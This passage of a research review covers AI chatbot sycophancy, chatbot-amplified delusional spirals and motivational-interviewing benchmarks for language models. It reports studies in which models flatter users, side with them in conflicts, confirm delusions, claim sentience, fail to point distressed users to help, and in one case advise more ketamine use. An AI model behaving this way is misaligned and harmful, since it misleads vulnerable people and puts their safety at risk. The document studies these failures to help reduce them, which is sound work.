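The 48% appears to be a difference in percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. The rates for advice and harmful actions count only replies that took a clear position. The typical model took one for 885 of the advice requests and 1,432 of the harmful statements, so most replies were too vague to count. For the Reddit posts, the researchers made the models give only a verdict, which may differ from what they would write to someone asking for help.

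Still, the Reddit readers also had only the writer's side of the story, and they found the writers at fault. So one-sided accounts can't fully explain why the models cleared half of those writers.

The team then tested how such replies affect people. A preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reported two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 adds a third, for a total of 2,405 participants. In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from Reddit and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the live experiment, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table compares people who got approval with those who got disapproval.

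| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dilemma, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The measure of willingness to repair combined apologising, acting to improve the situation, and changing one's own behaviour. On the seven-point scales, the live chat raised participants' sense of being right by about one point and lowered their willingness to repair by about half a point. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had met disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met approval.

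People also rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the tone and live-chat experiments, they trusted the approving AI 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They described the approving chatbot as objective and fair about as often as the disapproving one, so we can't rely on users to notice when a model is siding with them.

These experiments compare two extremes. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may come from people who felt worse about themselves after being condemned. The researchers chose ambiguous and fairly minor disputes for the live chat, so nobody knows which participants should have apologised. The experiments show convincingly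 that a model's verdict can move people, but no chatbot validated feelings while withholding a verdict, so they don't show that validating a feeling has the same effect.

The researchers left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval. This is a problem for a cautious model, because if it comforts Martin without commenting on the text he is about to send, he may well take its silence as a yes. It has to tell him explicitly that it doesn't know why his sister stopped ringing.

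Rewriting the replies in a friendlier tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. A model could probably stay warm while withholding its verdict, although training a model to be warm can also make it more agreeable. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A simple remedy would be to ask Martin what the last three weeks might have been like for his sister. These experiments haven't shown that this works, but developers could easily test it.

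### Scoring the slide into sycophancy

Developers need a way to score replies so they can tell validation from sycophancy. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) rates replies on a scale of how strongly they support the user's perspective.

| Level | Stance | A possible reply to Martin |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Critical | Questions or criticises his view | "You're reading a lot into three weeks." |
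| 1. Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes it | "People stop ringing for many reasons." |
| 2. Affirmative | Gives polite, limited support | "That sounds painful. It may be worth asking her why." |
| 3. Sycophantic | Takes his side and praises him | "You're right, and it's brave of you to face it." |
| 4. Hyper-sycophantic | Glorifies his view | "Your insight into people is extraordinary." |

Just over 1,000 people read replies written for each level and rated them on six statements, such as whether the assistant "over-validated my perspective". Perceived sycophancy rose through the levels, especially from Affirmative to Sycophantic. Trust and perceived competence peaked at Neutral or Affirmative, then fell. Warmth mostly followed the same pattern, except in personal relationship conflicts like the one in Martin's message, where it rose again for the most flattering replies.

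It seems odd that trust fell with sycophancy here when Cheng and colleagues found that it rose. A second measure suggests a reason. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had 877 people rate conversations between users and chatbots, and reduced an initial pool of 30 statements to eight. These fall into three groups:

- **Uncritical agreement** means supporting the user's view without disagreeing or questioning assumptions.
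- **Obsequiousness** means flattering the user and trying to please them.
- **Excitement** means being enthusiastic about the conversation.

Raters trusted obsequious chatbots less (correlations of -.26 and -.34 in the two main samples), but uncritical agreement was almost unrelated to trust (-.01 and .02). They also saw agreeing chatbots as more empathic (.34 in both samples). People seem to dislike flattery but accept agreement, or even mistake it for understanding. Yu and Rau's sycophantic replies contained a lot of praise, which may be why trust fell, whereas the replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments mainly told people they were in the right. If this explanation is correct, a company that responded to complaints by removing the compliments could end up with a model that users trust more and that takes their side just as often.

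Neither measure scores support for the user's feelings, interpretation and plan separately. The better reply to Martin strongly supports his hurt, questions his interpretation and encourages him to slow down, but a single score for supporting his "perspective" combines all three. On Rehani and colleagues' scale, failing to question the user counts towards sycophancy, so a chatbot could be rated more sycophantic for spending its first two turns just listening. Separate scores would be more useful to a developer, because a model should be able to score high on validating feelings while scoring low on approving plans it knows little about.

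Yu and Rau also tested ten newer models on 20 real conflicts, using the models themselves as raters. GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 averaged above 4.3 on the seven-point scale, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest. Personal conflicts drew more sycophantic replies than conflicts at work. The ranking matters less than the size of the differences, because companies have since released stronger models and the AI raters did not use the scale quite as people did. The models differed clearly in how far they took the user's side in the same conflicts, which suggests that developers have some control over it.

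### Users who want to be validated

Some users object that they came for validation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. By its rough keyword count, about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 9% raised serious concerns.

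The people who valued validation were often dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse, get through a mental health crisis or calm an autistic meltdown, and a few said it had saved their lives. These accounts come from people who chose to post, so they can't show how often validation helps, but they are a good reason not to train it out of models.

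However, much of what these users praise isn't endorsement. One, who described themselves as a mental health practitioner, liked hearing that it took "immense courage to seek support now", which recognises an effort without judging anyone else. Another defended ChatGPT by citing Rogers's unconditional positive regard, but Rogers would have accepted Martin without agreeing that his sister was the villain.

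Abuse is the difficult case, because the user may badly need someone to confirm their interpretation. A person whose partner reads their messages and forbids them to see friends may have heard for years that they are overreacting. A model that responds by asking how the partner feels could do real harm. The model should say that the behaviour described is controlling and that the user's fear makes sense. Separating what the user witnessed from what they guess about motives helps here too, though it can fail if the user leaves out something important.

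Coldness has drawbacks too. Noshin and colleagues found complaints when ChatGPT became colder, although complaints are not a measure of harm. In Yu and Rau's study, people found critical replies the least warm. The clearest evidence comes from Nils and Rimé's experiment, where people whose friends stayed neutral felt lonelier and less close to those friends straight afterwards. But a model can be warm without agreeing. It can tell Martin that anyone would be hurt and still ask what happened the last time he spoke to his sister.

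Some of the forum's users worried about the opposite problem. One described people who grow isolated and "feel validated in distancing themselves from friends" because ChatGPT keeps telling them that the friends are at fault. They then have fewer people to offer another view, and may value the chatbot more as a result.

Other users had addressed the problem themselves by instructing the model to challenge their reasoning, and about 8% of the discussion concerned such custom prompts. These prompts probably help people who already suspect that the model is too agreeable. Martin, who is about to send a text at one in the morning, is unlikely to open the settings menu first, so the model's default behaviour has to protect him.

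## Validation when the person holds a delusional belief

Separating what people witnessed from what they are guessing works for most family quarrels, but not when they misperceive things or reason wrongly about them. For example, Martin might write, "My sister has had microphones put in the walls. I can hear them clicking at night. I haven't slept since Sunday." He is describing something he heard, and he is as frightened as he would be if the microphones existed.

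The DSM, American psychiatry's diagnostic manual, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". They can be part of psychosis, which may also involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking. The usual advice is to validate the feeling and question the interpretation. Validating the feeling is still right when the person has a delusion, but questioning the interpretation may make them defend the belief harder.

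### Neither arguing nor agreeing

Clinical guidance recommends non-collusive empathy, which means taking the person's experience seriously without going along with the belief. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) draw on this guidance to judge chatbots in *Lost in Delusion*.

| What the clinician does | What Martin might hear |
|---|---|
| Acknowledges the distress | "Three nights without sleep, and frightened in your own home. That sounds exhausting." |
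| Explores its effect | "When you feel listened to, what do you do?" |
| Neither argues nor agrees | "I don't see it the way you do, but I can tell how real it is to you." |
| Turns towards safety and care | "Who could be with you tonight? I'd like a doctor to see you today." |

The wording of the second line matters because "When did she put them in?" would also sound interested, but it would imply that the microphones exist.

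In *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?*, Zangrilli, Ducci and colleagues (2014) recorded 14 first meetings between psychiatrists and newly admitted patients in a Rome hospital. They found 296 passages where a psychiatrist addressed a delusion. In 127, the psychiatrist asked what the patient believed, and in 52, the psychiatrist explored emotions, behaviour or the reason for admission. In the other 117, the psychiatrist questioned the belief, either by challenging it directly (76) or by suggesting another explanation (41). Both ways of questioning the belief sometimes made patients defensive. When one psychiatrist asked whether the patient might be exaggerating or mistaken, the patient replied, "I am not wrong at all."

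One case in the study shows why clinicians ask about a belief before reacting to it. A patient was convinced that worms were eating their body, and when the psychiatrist asked about this, the patient revealed that they had been putting hydrochloric acid on their skin. A listener who only offered comfort, or only explained that there were no worms, might never have learned about the acid. The study covered five psychiatrists and did not follow the patients afterwards, so it can't show that non-collusive empathy leads to better recovery.

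### What the psychiatrist already knows

A model could ask the same question, but it would know much less about the person answering. The patients in Rome were already in hospital, with clinical records and staff around them. Their psychiatrists also used what relatives had reported. One mentioned hearing that the patient slept in a cupboard or on a chair, and others asked what the patient's parents thought. In four of the 14 meetings, the psychiatrist explored whether symptoms had followed a break in medication.

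Martin's history could change what his message means. If he drinks heavily and stopped on Sunday, the clicking may be a symptom of alcohol withdrawal, and he may need a hospital tonight. If he has had a psychotic episode before, his doctor will know which medication helped. A psychiatrist could also ring his sister, who might say he has been sleeping in his car, or even that a landlord did put something in the walls.

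A model can ask Martin about drink, sleep and medication, but it has only his answers, and a man who thinks his family is spying on him may not tell it what they say. It therefore shouldn't tell him he is delusional, but it should urge him to get help without waiting for certainty, because three nights without sleep and new sounds in the walls are reason enough for him to see a doctor.

### The same crisis with and without a delusion

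Aquilina and colleagues tested whether models respond this way. They collected 40 reports from journalism, court filings and medical case studies of people whose delusions had developed or deepened during long chatbot use. They then had a Claude model recombine details from these cases to create 30 fictional people. Each believed that they were in a real relationship with the chatbot, that it was conscious, or that they had a divine mission.

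Another model played these people in 16-turn conversations. Their distress rose from none to hints of self-harm, suicide or violence at one of three speeds, but the speed made no detectable difference. Each delusional conversation had a matched version with the same person and level of distress but no delusion. The team produced 4,200 conversations using six chatbots and eight ways of prompting them. A separate model scored every reply, and its safety scores agreed well with human raters' scores.

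The table shows results without any special prompting. A safety intervention means telling the person to seek professional, medical or social support.

| Model | Replies that confirmed the delusion or let it pass | Interventions once the user hinted at harm, without a delusion | The same, with a delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Under 5% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | Under 5% | 97% | 98% |
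| Llama-3.3-70B | 41% | 63% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% to 61% | 59% | 49% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 53% to 61% | 42% | 12% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% to 61% | 29% | 6% |

The 41% to 61% in the first column overstates how often the open models agreed, because it includes replies that neither confirmed nor denied the belief but carried on with the conversation. A psychiatrist who asked where the worms came from might have scored badly too. The fall in interventions is harder to excuse. After the user hinted at harm, OLMo intervened at least once in 66% of ordinary conversations but in only 22% of the delusional ones.

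These models could detect the user's distress. When the researchers had them rate it before replying, they chose the highest rating in at least 88% of the final, most dangerous turns, whether or not the user had a delusion. But their replies often failed to address the distress. When one simulated user said she had skipped lunch because texting the chatbot satisfied her more than food, OLMo told her to enjoy "being full in your heart".

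The two safest models differed in warmth. GPT-5.5 told a user who was hurting herself, "I can understand that without agreeing that you should keep hurting yourself." It then suggested what she could say to a crisis line if she didn't want advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 told a sleepless man who thought the model was becoming conscious, "I can't be your lifeline." This reply was honest and safe, but raters would find it hard to call it empathic. The model also scored as more dismissive of feelings than GPT-5.5 (0.71 against 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 2). Only GPT-5.5's reply followed all four parts of the clinical advice.

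### Accepting the premise

In 50 matched pairs of conversations, the team counted how many turns in a row the model had accepted the user's premises before the user hinted at harm. They separately counted how many turns in a row it had validated the user's emotions before that point.

| Longer run of | Link with intervening, no delusion | Link with intervening, delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Premise acceptance | Slightly more likely (correlation 0.26) | Less likely (-0.44) |
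| Emotional validation | Less likely (about -0.33) | Less likely (about -0.33) |

The two contexts differ in what follows from accepting the person's premise. Accepting "I've stopped eating and I can't cope" gives the model a reason to send for help, while accepting "I don't need food because I have you" gives it a reason not to. Validation isn't harmless either, since long runs of it were associated with fewer interventions in both contexts.

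Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each unchallenged premise makes it harder for the model to change course, and call this build-up "narrative debt". This explanation is plausible, but the correlations combine six models. Weak models may both accept more premises and intervene less, which would produce the same pattern without any build-up.

The team also tried to repair the four open models by adding a step before each reply.

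| Added step | Delusion score (0 to 2, lower is safer) | Interventions after hints of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 36% |
| Summarise the conversation | 0.94 | 28% |
| Recommend how to reply | 0.88 | 34% |
| Rate the user's distress | 0.83 | 38% |
| Rate distress, then recommend | 0.75 | 43% |
| Fixed instruction to be careful | 0.75 | 40% |
| Check for a delusion | 0.66 | 39% |
| Check for a delusion, then recommend | 0.60 | 45% |

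Rating distress raised interventions from 47% to 58% in ordinary conversations but only from 36% to 38% in delusional ones. The benefit mostly disappeared in delusional conversations, although the paper's abstract describes the step as backfiring. Summarising clearly made things worse in these conversations, probably because the model restated the delusion to itself before answering. This is awkward for a counselling assistant, since summaries are among the safer listening techniques in other conversations. A summary that attributes each claim to the user might avoid the problem, but the study didn't test one.

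Checking for a delusion and then planning a reply worked best, but this method depends on the model recognising delusions. OLMo missed 80% of delusional turns, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged delusions in 62% of the turns that had none. In one of these, a woman wanted to try sage and lavender oil for her sick mother. The model classed this as a spiritual delusion and began questioning her reasons. A developer who relied on this check would risk treating ordinary religious or cultural beliefs as symptoms. Improving the training examples may work better than adding a prompt.

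The simulations probably exaggerate the problem in one way, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to greet validation with excitement and never to correct the chatbot's claims about itself, whereas real users sometimes have doubts. They probably also understate it, because they lasted only 16 turns, while *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users drifting towards delusions over days or weeks. The simulations also left out persecutory delusions like Martin's, which nine of the 14 patients in Rome had. The good results for two commercial models are encouraging, but they don't show how those models behave weeks into a conversation with someone like Martin.

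### How a rational person can spiral

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which a user who reasons perfectly can still become nearly certain of something false after talking with a sycophantic chatbot.

Suppose Martin is undecided about whether his sister is plotting against him, and in fact she isn't. Each round of conversation has four steps:

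1. Martin says which way he leans. The more strongly he believes something, the more likely he is to say it.
2. The chatbot privately finds two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing to a plot.
3. The chatbot mentions one of them. If it is impartial, it picks at random and reports it accurately. If it is sycophantic, it picks or invents whatever best supports what Martin has just said.
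4. Martin updates his belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. He assumes that the chatbot chose impartially.

Each piece of evidence multiplies or divides his odds by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4). If he starts from even odds, he becomes 99% sure of the plot once the pieces of evidence for it outnumber those against it by 12. This almost never happens with an impartial chatbot, which supports the plot only 40% of the time. When the chatbot always invents support for what he says, his chance early remarks determine what he comes to believe, and half of the simulated users became convinced of the falsehood.

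Banning the chatbot from inventing facts helps but doesn't solve the problem. There is a 64% chance that at least one of the two true facts points to a plot, so a chatbot that always picks the agreeable fact will support Martin's suspicion 64% of the time he voices it. When he voices trust in his sister instead, the chatbot will contradict him 16% of the time. At these rates, once Martin is about 71% sure of the plot, the chatbot will, on average, push him further from the truth, even though it never lies.

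Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Even when the chatbot was sycophantic in only one reply out of ten, users became convinced of the falsehood significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. This was true whether or not the chatbot could invent evidence.

They then warned the user, Martin, that the chatbot might be flattering him, and he estimated how much. The warning lowered the risk considerably, and very sycophantic chatbots were easy to detect. But a chatbot that could invent evidence still misled warned users more often than an impartial one when 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic. A truthful sycophantic chatbot misled them more than one that invented evidence, because carefully chosen facts are harder to recognise as flattery. These results fit the earlier experiment, in which warning labels did not reduce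 a sycophantic chatbot's influence.

This simulation shows that selective agreement could be enough to cause a spiral, but not that it caused any particular one. The simulated user also hears only from the chatbot. Martin's counsellor or sister could supply evidence that the chatbot hadn't selected, which may be one reason isolation is so dangerous. A delusion in the DSM's sense resists evidence, so someone who updates correctly on every fact does not have one. The model therefore explains how a person might become convinced better than why they stay convinced.

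### What real conversations contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The users or their families provided the logs. Many of the users came through a support group, and journalists had covered some of the cases. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

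The team developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, and had a Gemini model apply them to every message. Its labels agreed moderately with those of human raters. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of theirs, and attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side, though this may be because people who are already attached talk for longer.

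The most widely reported result is that the chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages (the paper also gives a figure of more than 80%). However, the researchers counted reflective summaries as sycophancy, and these alone made up 36.3% of chatbot messages, so a counsellor who reflected well would have scored as sycophantic too. The researchers also often noticed a chatbot rephrasing and extending the user's idea, then telling the user that they were unique and that the idea had enormous implications. A counsellor would not have added this flattery, which sounded like understanding because it followed a reflection.

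These logs can't show how common such episodes are, because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how often the same chatbots claimed sentience or praised ideas in conversations that ended well.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, asked whether the users or the chatbots were leading. Their data, 390,447 messages from 19 people, appear to be largely the same logs, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then tested how well earlier messages predicted later ones. Adding the chatbots' messages substantially improved predictions of what users said next, which should not have happened if the chatbots had only echoed their users.

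Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while its influence on them was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's earlier messages influenced its later ones most strongly of all, and once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. This supports the idea of narrative debt and suggests that developers should test whether a model can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one.

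Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that prediction does not prove causation. Someone who is becoming manic may write more delusional messages every hour whatever the chatbot says. The labels also missed about a fifth of users' delusional messages. Because a chatbot tends to endorse what the user has just said, its reply may reveal a delusion that the label on the user's message missed. The chatbot would then seem to influence the user when its reply only reflected the user's existing belief more accurately than the label did.

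*DelusionEval (2026)* found that current chatbots still showed behaviours linked to delusional spirals. It tested them on 677 conversation histories taken from the transcripts of 18 users who reported such spirals.

### Cause, amplifier or bystander

Researchers disagree about whether chatbots cause these episodes, amplify delusions that are already forming, or merely accompany an illness that would have developed anyway.

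People have long built delusions around new technology. Psychiatric writing from 1919 describes patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them through invisible wires. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* covers recent equivalents, such as patients who thought their phones were reading their thoughts. Unlike a radio, however, a chatbot can agree with a particular user or advise them to stop seeing their family. This weakens the view that chatbots supply the theme of a delusion but not the illness.

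The argument that chatbots cause delusions relies heavily on people with no previous illness. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. On a chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. But Aquilina and colleagues record that he was fragile after a breakup, and ketamine can produce psychotic symptoms. Nobody can know whether he would have stayed well without the chatbot. The title of another case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, attributes the illness to a substance and mentions the chatbot only as corroborating the delusions.

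According to *The Parallel Consultation*, reports so far can suggest mechanisms such as sycophancy but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven papers on the subject, six conceptual and one based on simulated users.

Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports a search of the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Psychosis linked to AI was rare, and most common among people having their first psychotic episode, who made up 61% of the cases according to *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026). Chatbots might help trigger first episodes, but people in a first episode may also be more likely to take strange new experiences to a chatbot because they don't yet have a diagnosis or a psychiatrist.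 OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users (about 560,000 people) show signs of psychosis or mania doesn't show whether chatbots contribute, because a user base that large would include many people with these conditions even if chatbots had no effect.

Amplification is the best supported of the three. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a person's existing vulnerabilities interact with sycophancy and invented facts. This fits both the vulnerable patients in the case reports and the timing in the chat logs. Moore is similarly careful, saying in Dupré's (2026) *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" the spirals. The decisive experiment would expose people to a chatbot that endorses their delusions, so researchers can't ethically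 run it. AI companies could get stronger evidence by checking whether signs of psychosis among existing users fall after an update makes a model less agreeable.

A developer doesn't need to wait for the answer. Advice to take more ketamine is dangerous whether or not the chatbot started the delusion. If people in a first episode often confide in a chatbot before they see a doctor, its reply may be the first response anyone gives to the belief. *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder* notes that a psychiatrist's first response to a delusion may determine whether the patient accepts treatment. If the same is true of a chatbot, either agreeing with Martin about the microphones or bluntly telling him he is imagining them could make him less willing to see a doctor.

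## Motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing (MI) responds to what a person has already said, as reflection and validation do, but it also tries to influence what they say next. The psychologist William Miller introduced it in 1983 and developed it with Stephen Rollnick, mainly for people who are unsure whether to change. If a client half wants to cut down on drinking and his counsellor argues for it, he will probably argue against it. In MI, the counsellor tries to get him to make the case for change himself.

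*Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing* reports that reviews have found MI helps people with substance use problems, though the effects are small to moderate and vary a good deal. MI also has detailed scoring manuals, so developers can check how closely a chatbot follows the method. The evidence and the manuals make MI attractive to transfer, but it steers people towards a goal, so its safety depends partly on who chose the goal.

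### From engaging to planning

*Motivational Interviewing for Workers with Disabling Musculoskeletal Disorders* describes four processes in an MI conversation. Engaging builds a working relationship, focusing settles on an agenda, evoking gets the client to voice their own arguments for change, and planning produces a commitment and specific steps. In this example, a doctor has already told Martin that he can safely cut down.

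| Process | The counsellor says | Martin answers | What she is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging | "How have the evenings been?" | "Quiet. I open a bottle so I don't notice." | Open question about his life, not his drinking |
| Engaging | "You drink so you don't notice the quiet." | "Most nights, yes." | Simple reflection |
| Focusing | "We could talk about the drinking, your sleep or your sister. What matters most to you?" | "The drinking. Weeknights, anyway." | Open question that lets him choose the subject |
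| Evoking | "What would be better if you didn't drink on weeknights?" | "I'd be sharper at work. But it's the only way I get to sleep." | Open question that invites reasons to change |
| Evoking | "Sleep is a worry, and you miss being good at your job." | "I was good at it. I want that back." | Complex reflection that builds on his reason to change |
| Evoking | "You'd like people to be able to rely on you again." | "Yes. I can't carry on like this." | Complex reflection that takes the same reason further |
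| Planning | "What could a first night without a drink look like?" | "Tuesday. I could eat at my sister's." | Open question that leaves the plan to him |

"I'd be sharper at work" is change talk, while "It's the only way I get to sleep" is sustain talk, which means anything a person says in favour of staying as they are. The counsellor acknowledges both but builds on the change talk, and much of the steering in MI happens through this choice of what to reflect. If she had said, "You can't imagine getting to sleep without it," she would have been just as accurate, but Martin would probably have gone on to explain why he needs the bottle.

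Counsellors also notice which kind of change talk they are hearing. Desires, reasons and needs usually come first ("I want that back"), and commitments and first steps come later ("Tuesday"). If the counsellor had asked for a plan in her second sentence, Martin might well have backed away. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with a quit-smoking chatbot called MIBot. Clinicians working on it found that early versions brought up smoking too quickly, so they changed its instructions to make it build rapport first and delay planning until the smoker used less sustain talk.

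### From the counsellor's words to the client's behaviour

The theory behind MI is a causal chain with three steps:

1. The counsellor asks open questions, reflects and affirms, and avoids confronting or warning the client.
2. The client says more in favour of changing, relative to what they say against it.
3. The client's behaviour changes afterwards.

*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) tested the links in this chain. It pooled 36 studies in which coders had counted what counsellors and clients said. The studies had 3,025 participants, mostly people with alcohol or other drug problems. In the table, "MI-consistent" skills are those in step 1, and "risky behaviour" is whatever the client was trying to reduce, usually drinking.

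| What goes with what | Size of the correlation |
|---|---|
| More MI-consistent skills, more change talk | .55 |
| More MI-consistent skills, more sustain talk | .40 |
| More confronting, warning and unrequested advice, more sustain talk | .16 |
| Higher share of MI-consistent skills, higher share of change talk | .11 |
| Higher share of change talk, less risky behaviour later | .16 |
| More sustain talk, more risky behaviour later | .19 |
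| Amount of change talk and later behaviour | .01 (not significant) |
| Counsellor's empathy and later behaviour | .04 (not significant) |

The two largest correlations are partly due to session length, since longer sessions contain more of everything. The shares are a fairer test, and their correlations are much smaller. The counsellor's share of MI-consistent skills accounts for about 1% of the variation in clients' share of change talk, which in turn accounts for less than 3% of the variation in later behaviour. Multiplying the two correlations gives a rough estimate of how much a counsellor's technique affects behaviour through what the client says. The result is about .02, which is close to zero. Magill and colleagues still read their results as support for the chain, but they acknowledge that MI must involve more than the theory describes.

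The amount of change talk did not by itself predict how clients did. Clients did worse if they produced a lot of sustain talk, and better if change talk made up a larger share of the two combined. Martin could therefore give six good reasons to cut down and still be unlikely to do it, if he also gave eight reasons to carry on. A developer who wants to predict whether users will quit needs to compare how often they say they want to quit with how often they argue for carrying on.

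These correlations also can't show that talking causes change. Someone who has nearly decided to stop drinking will give fewer reasons to carry on, whoever is listening. A New Zealand trial that Sellman and colleagues reported in 2001 is better evidence that the counsellor's steering matters. They added either MI or non-directive counselling, in which the counsellor didn't try to steer the client, to the usual treatment for alcohol dependence. Six months later, the MI group had significantly lower rates of heavy drinking, but the non-directive group did no better than people who had only the usual treatment. The two kinds of counselling share most of their listening skills and differ mainly in whether the counsellor draws out change talk.

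Magill and colleagues also tested MI theorists' relational hypothesis, that a counsellor's empathy and collaborative spirit lead to change. They found no support for it. But the counsellors had trained for clinical trials under close monitoring, and averaged 4.3 out of 5 for empathy. With so few counsellors low in empathy, its effect would have been hard to detect. Elliott and Bohart found that empathy does predict outcome across psychotherapy more widely, so it would be premature to conclude that MI works without it.

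### Why listing pros and cons can backfire

Counsellors use the term "decisional balance" for a two-column list of the reasons for and against a choice. Benjamin Franklin recommended this method to his friend Joseph Priestley in 1772 for making a difficult decision. A model can write such a list in seconds, and the list may seem like the most respectful answer to a user who asks whether he should stop drinking on weeknights.

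A decisional balance, an exercise in which people weigh the pros and cons of changing, may make them less likely to change. Carey and colleagues (2006) ran a trial with 509 heavy drinkers, giving some motivational interviewing (MI) alone and others MI with a decisional balance. MI alone reduced drinking, but those who also did the exercise did no better than the comparison group. The researchers suspected that the exercise had reminded people what they liked about drinking. In four experiments by Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2012), weighing the pros and cons of a goal lowered commitment among people still deciding whether to pursue it.

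The likely explanation is that an undecided person already has reasons on both sides, and going over them equally gives the person more practice at arguing both. Martin ends up with a clearer account of why he can't decide. Miller and Rollnick included the exercise in their 1991 textbook, but by 2013 they were advising counsellors not to use it with undecided clients when the aim is change.

The effect reverses once someone has made a decision. In the same experiments, people who had already chosen their goal became more committed after considering both sides, perhaps because they were defending their choice. Evoking is unnecessary for people who have already decided, and may put them off. If Martin opens with "I'm not drinking this week, how do I get through Friday?", a model should help him plan Friday rather than return him to the question of why he wants to stop.

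Sometimes a counsellor shouldn't favour either side. It is for the person to decide whether to have children, donate a kidney or choose one cancer treatment over another. A decisional balance suits these decisions well because it doesn't push the person towards either option, and it may also reduce regret afterwards. A model therefore has to work out whether a decision calls for neutrality. Martin's drinking is damaging his sleep and his work, and he has asked for help with it, so MI is reasonable. If he asks whether to move back to his home town, the model shouldn't draw out only his reasons to go.

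A counsellor who avoids a formal list still acknowledges sustain talk when it comes up, but doesn't go looking for more. Skilled MI counsellors heard plenty of it in Magill and colleagues' data, and a client who can't mention the benefits of drinking will not feel understood.

### What the fidelity scores count

Fidelity means how closely a conversation follows the method it claims to use. Coders of MI sessions often report two scores:

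- **Share of complex reflections** = complex reflections ÷ all reflections
- **Reflection-to-question ratio** = reflections ÷ questions

Under the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI), a common coding manual, at least 40% of a counsellor's reflections must be complex for a fair rating and at least 50% for a good one. The ratio of reflections to questions must be at least 1 for fair and 2 for good.

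Martin's counsellor made three reflections, two of them complex, and asked four questions. Her share of complex reflections is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%, which is good. Her reflection-to-question ratio is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75, which is below fair. If a model kept these reflections and questions but added a complex reflection before each question, six of its seven reflections would be complex (86%) and its ratio would be 7 ÷ 4, or 1.75. Both scores would rise even if Martin gave the same answers.

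Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, used the MITI to score ten models at NIMHANS, a psychiatric institute in Bengaluru. They began with 96 short transcripts they had put together from training videos and remembered sessions. An addiction psychiatrist wrote the best counsellor lines she could, with no time limit, and each model wrote its own. No model confronted or pressured the client in any of these transcripts. Eight of the ten reached at least a fair standard on all the main measures.

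The three best models then took on transcripts of 34 real sessions between a psychiatrist and patients with substance use problems.

| Measure | Psychiatrist | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B and Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of complex reflections | 39% | 96% or more |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 1.2 | 2.8 to 8.7 |
| Typical words per turn | 7 | 27 to 46 |

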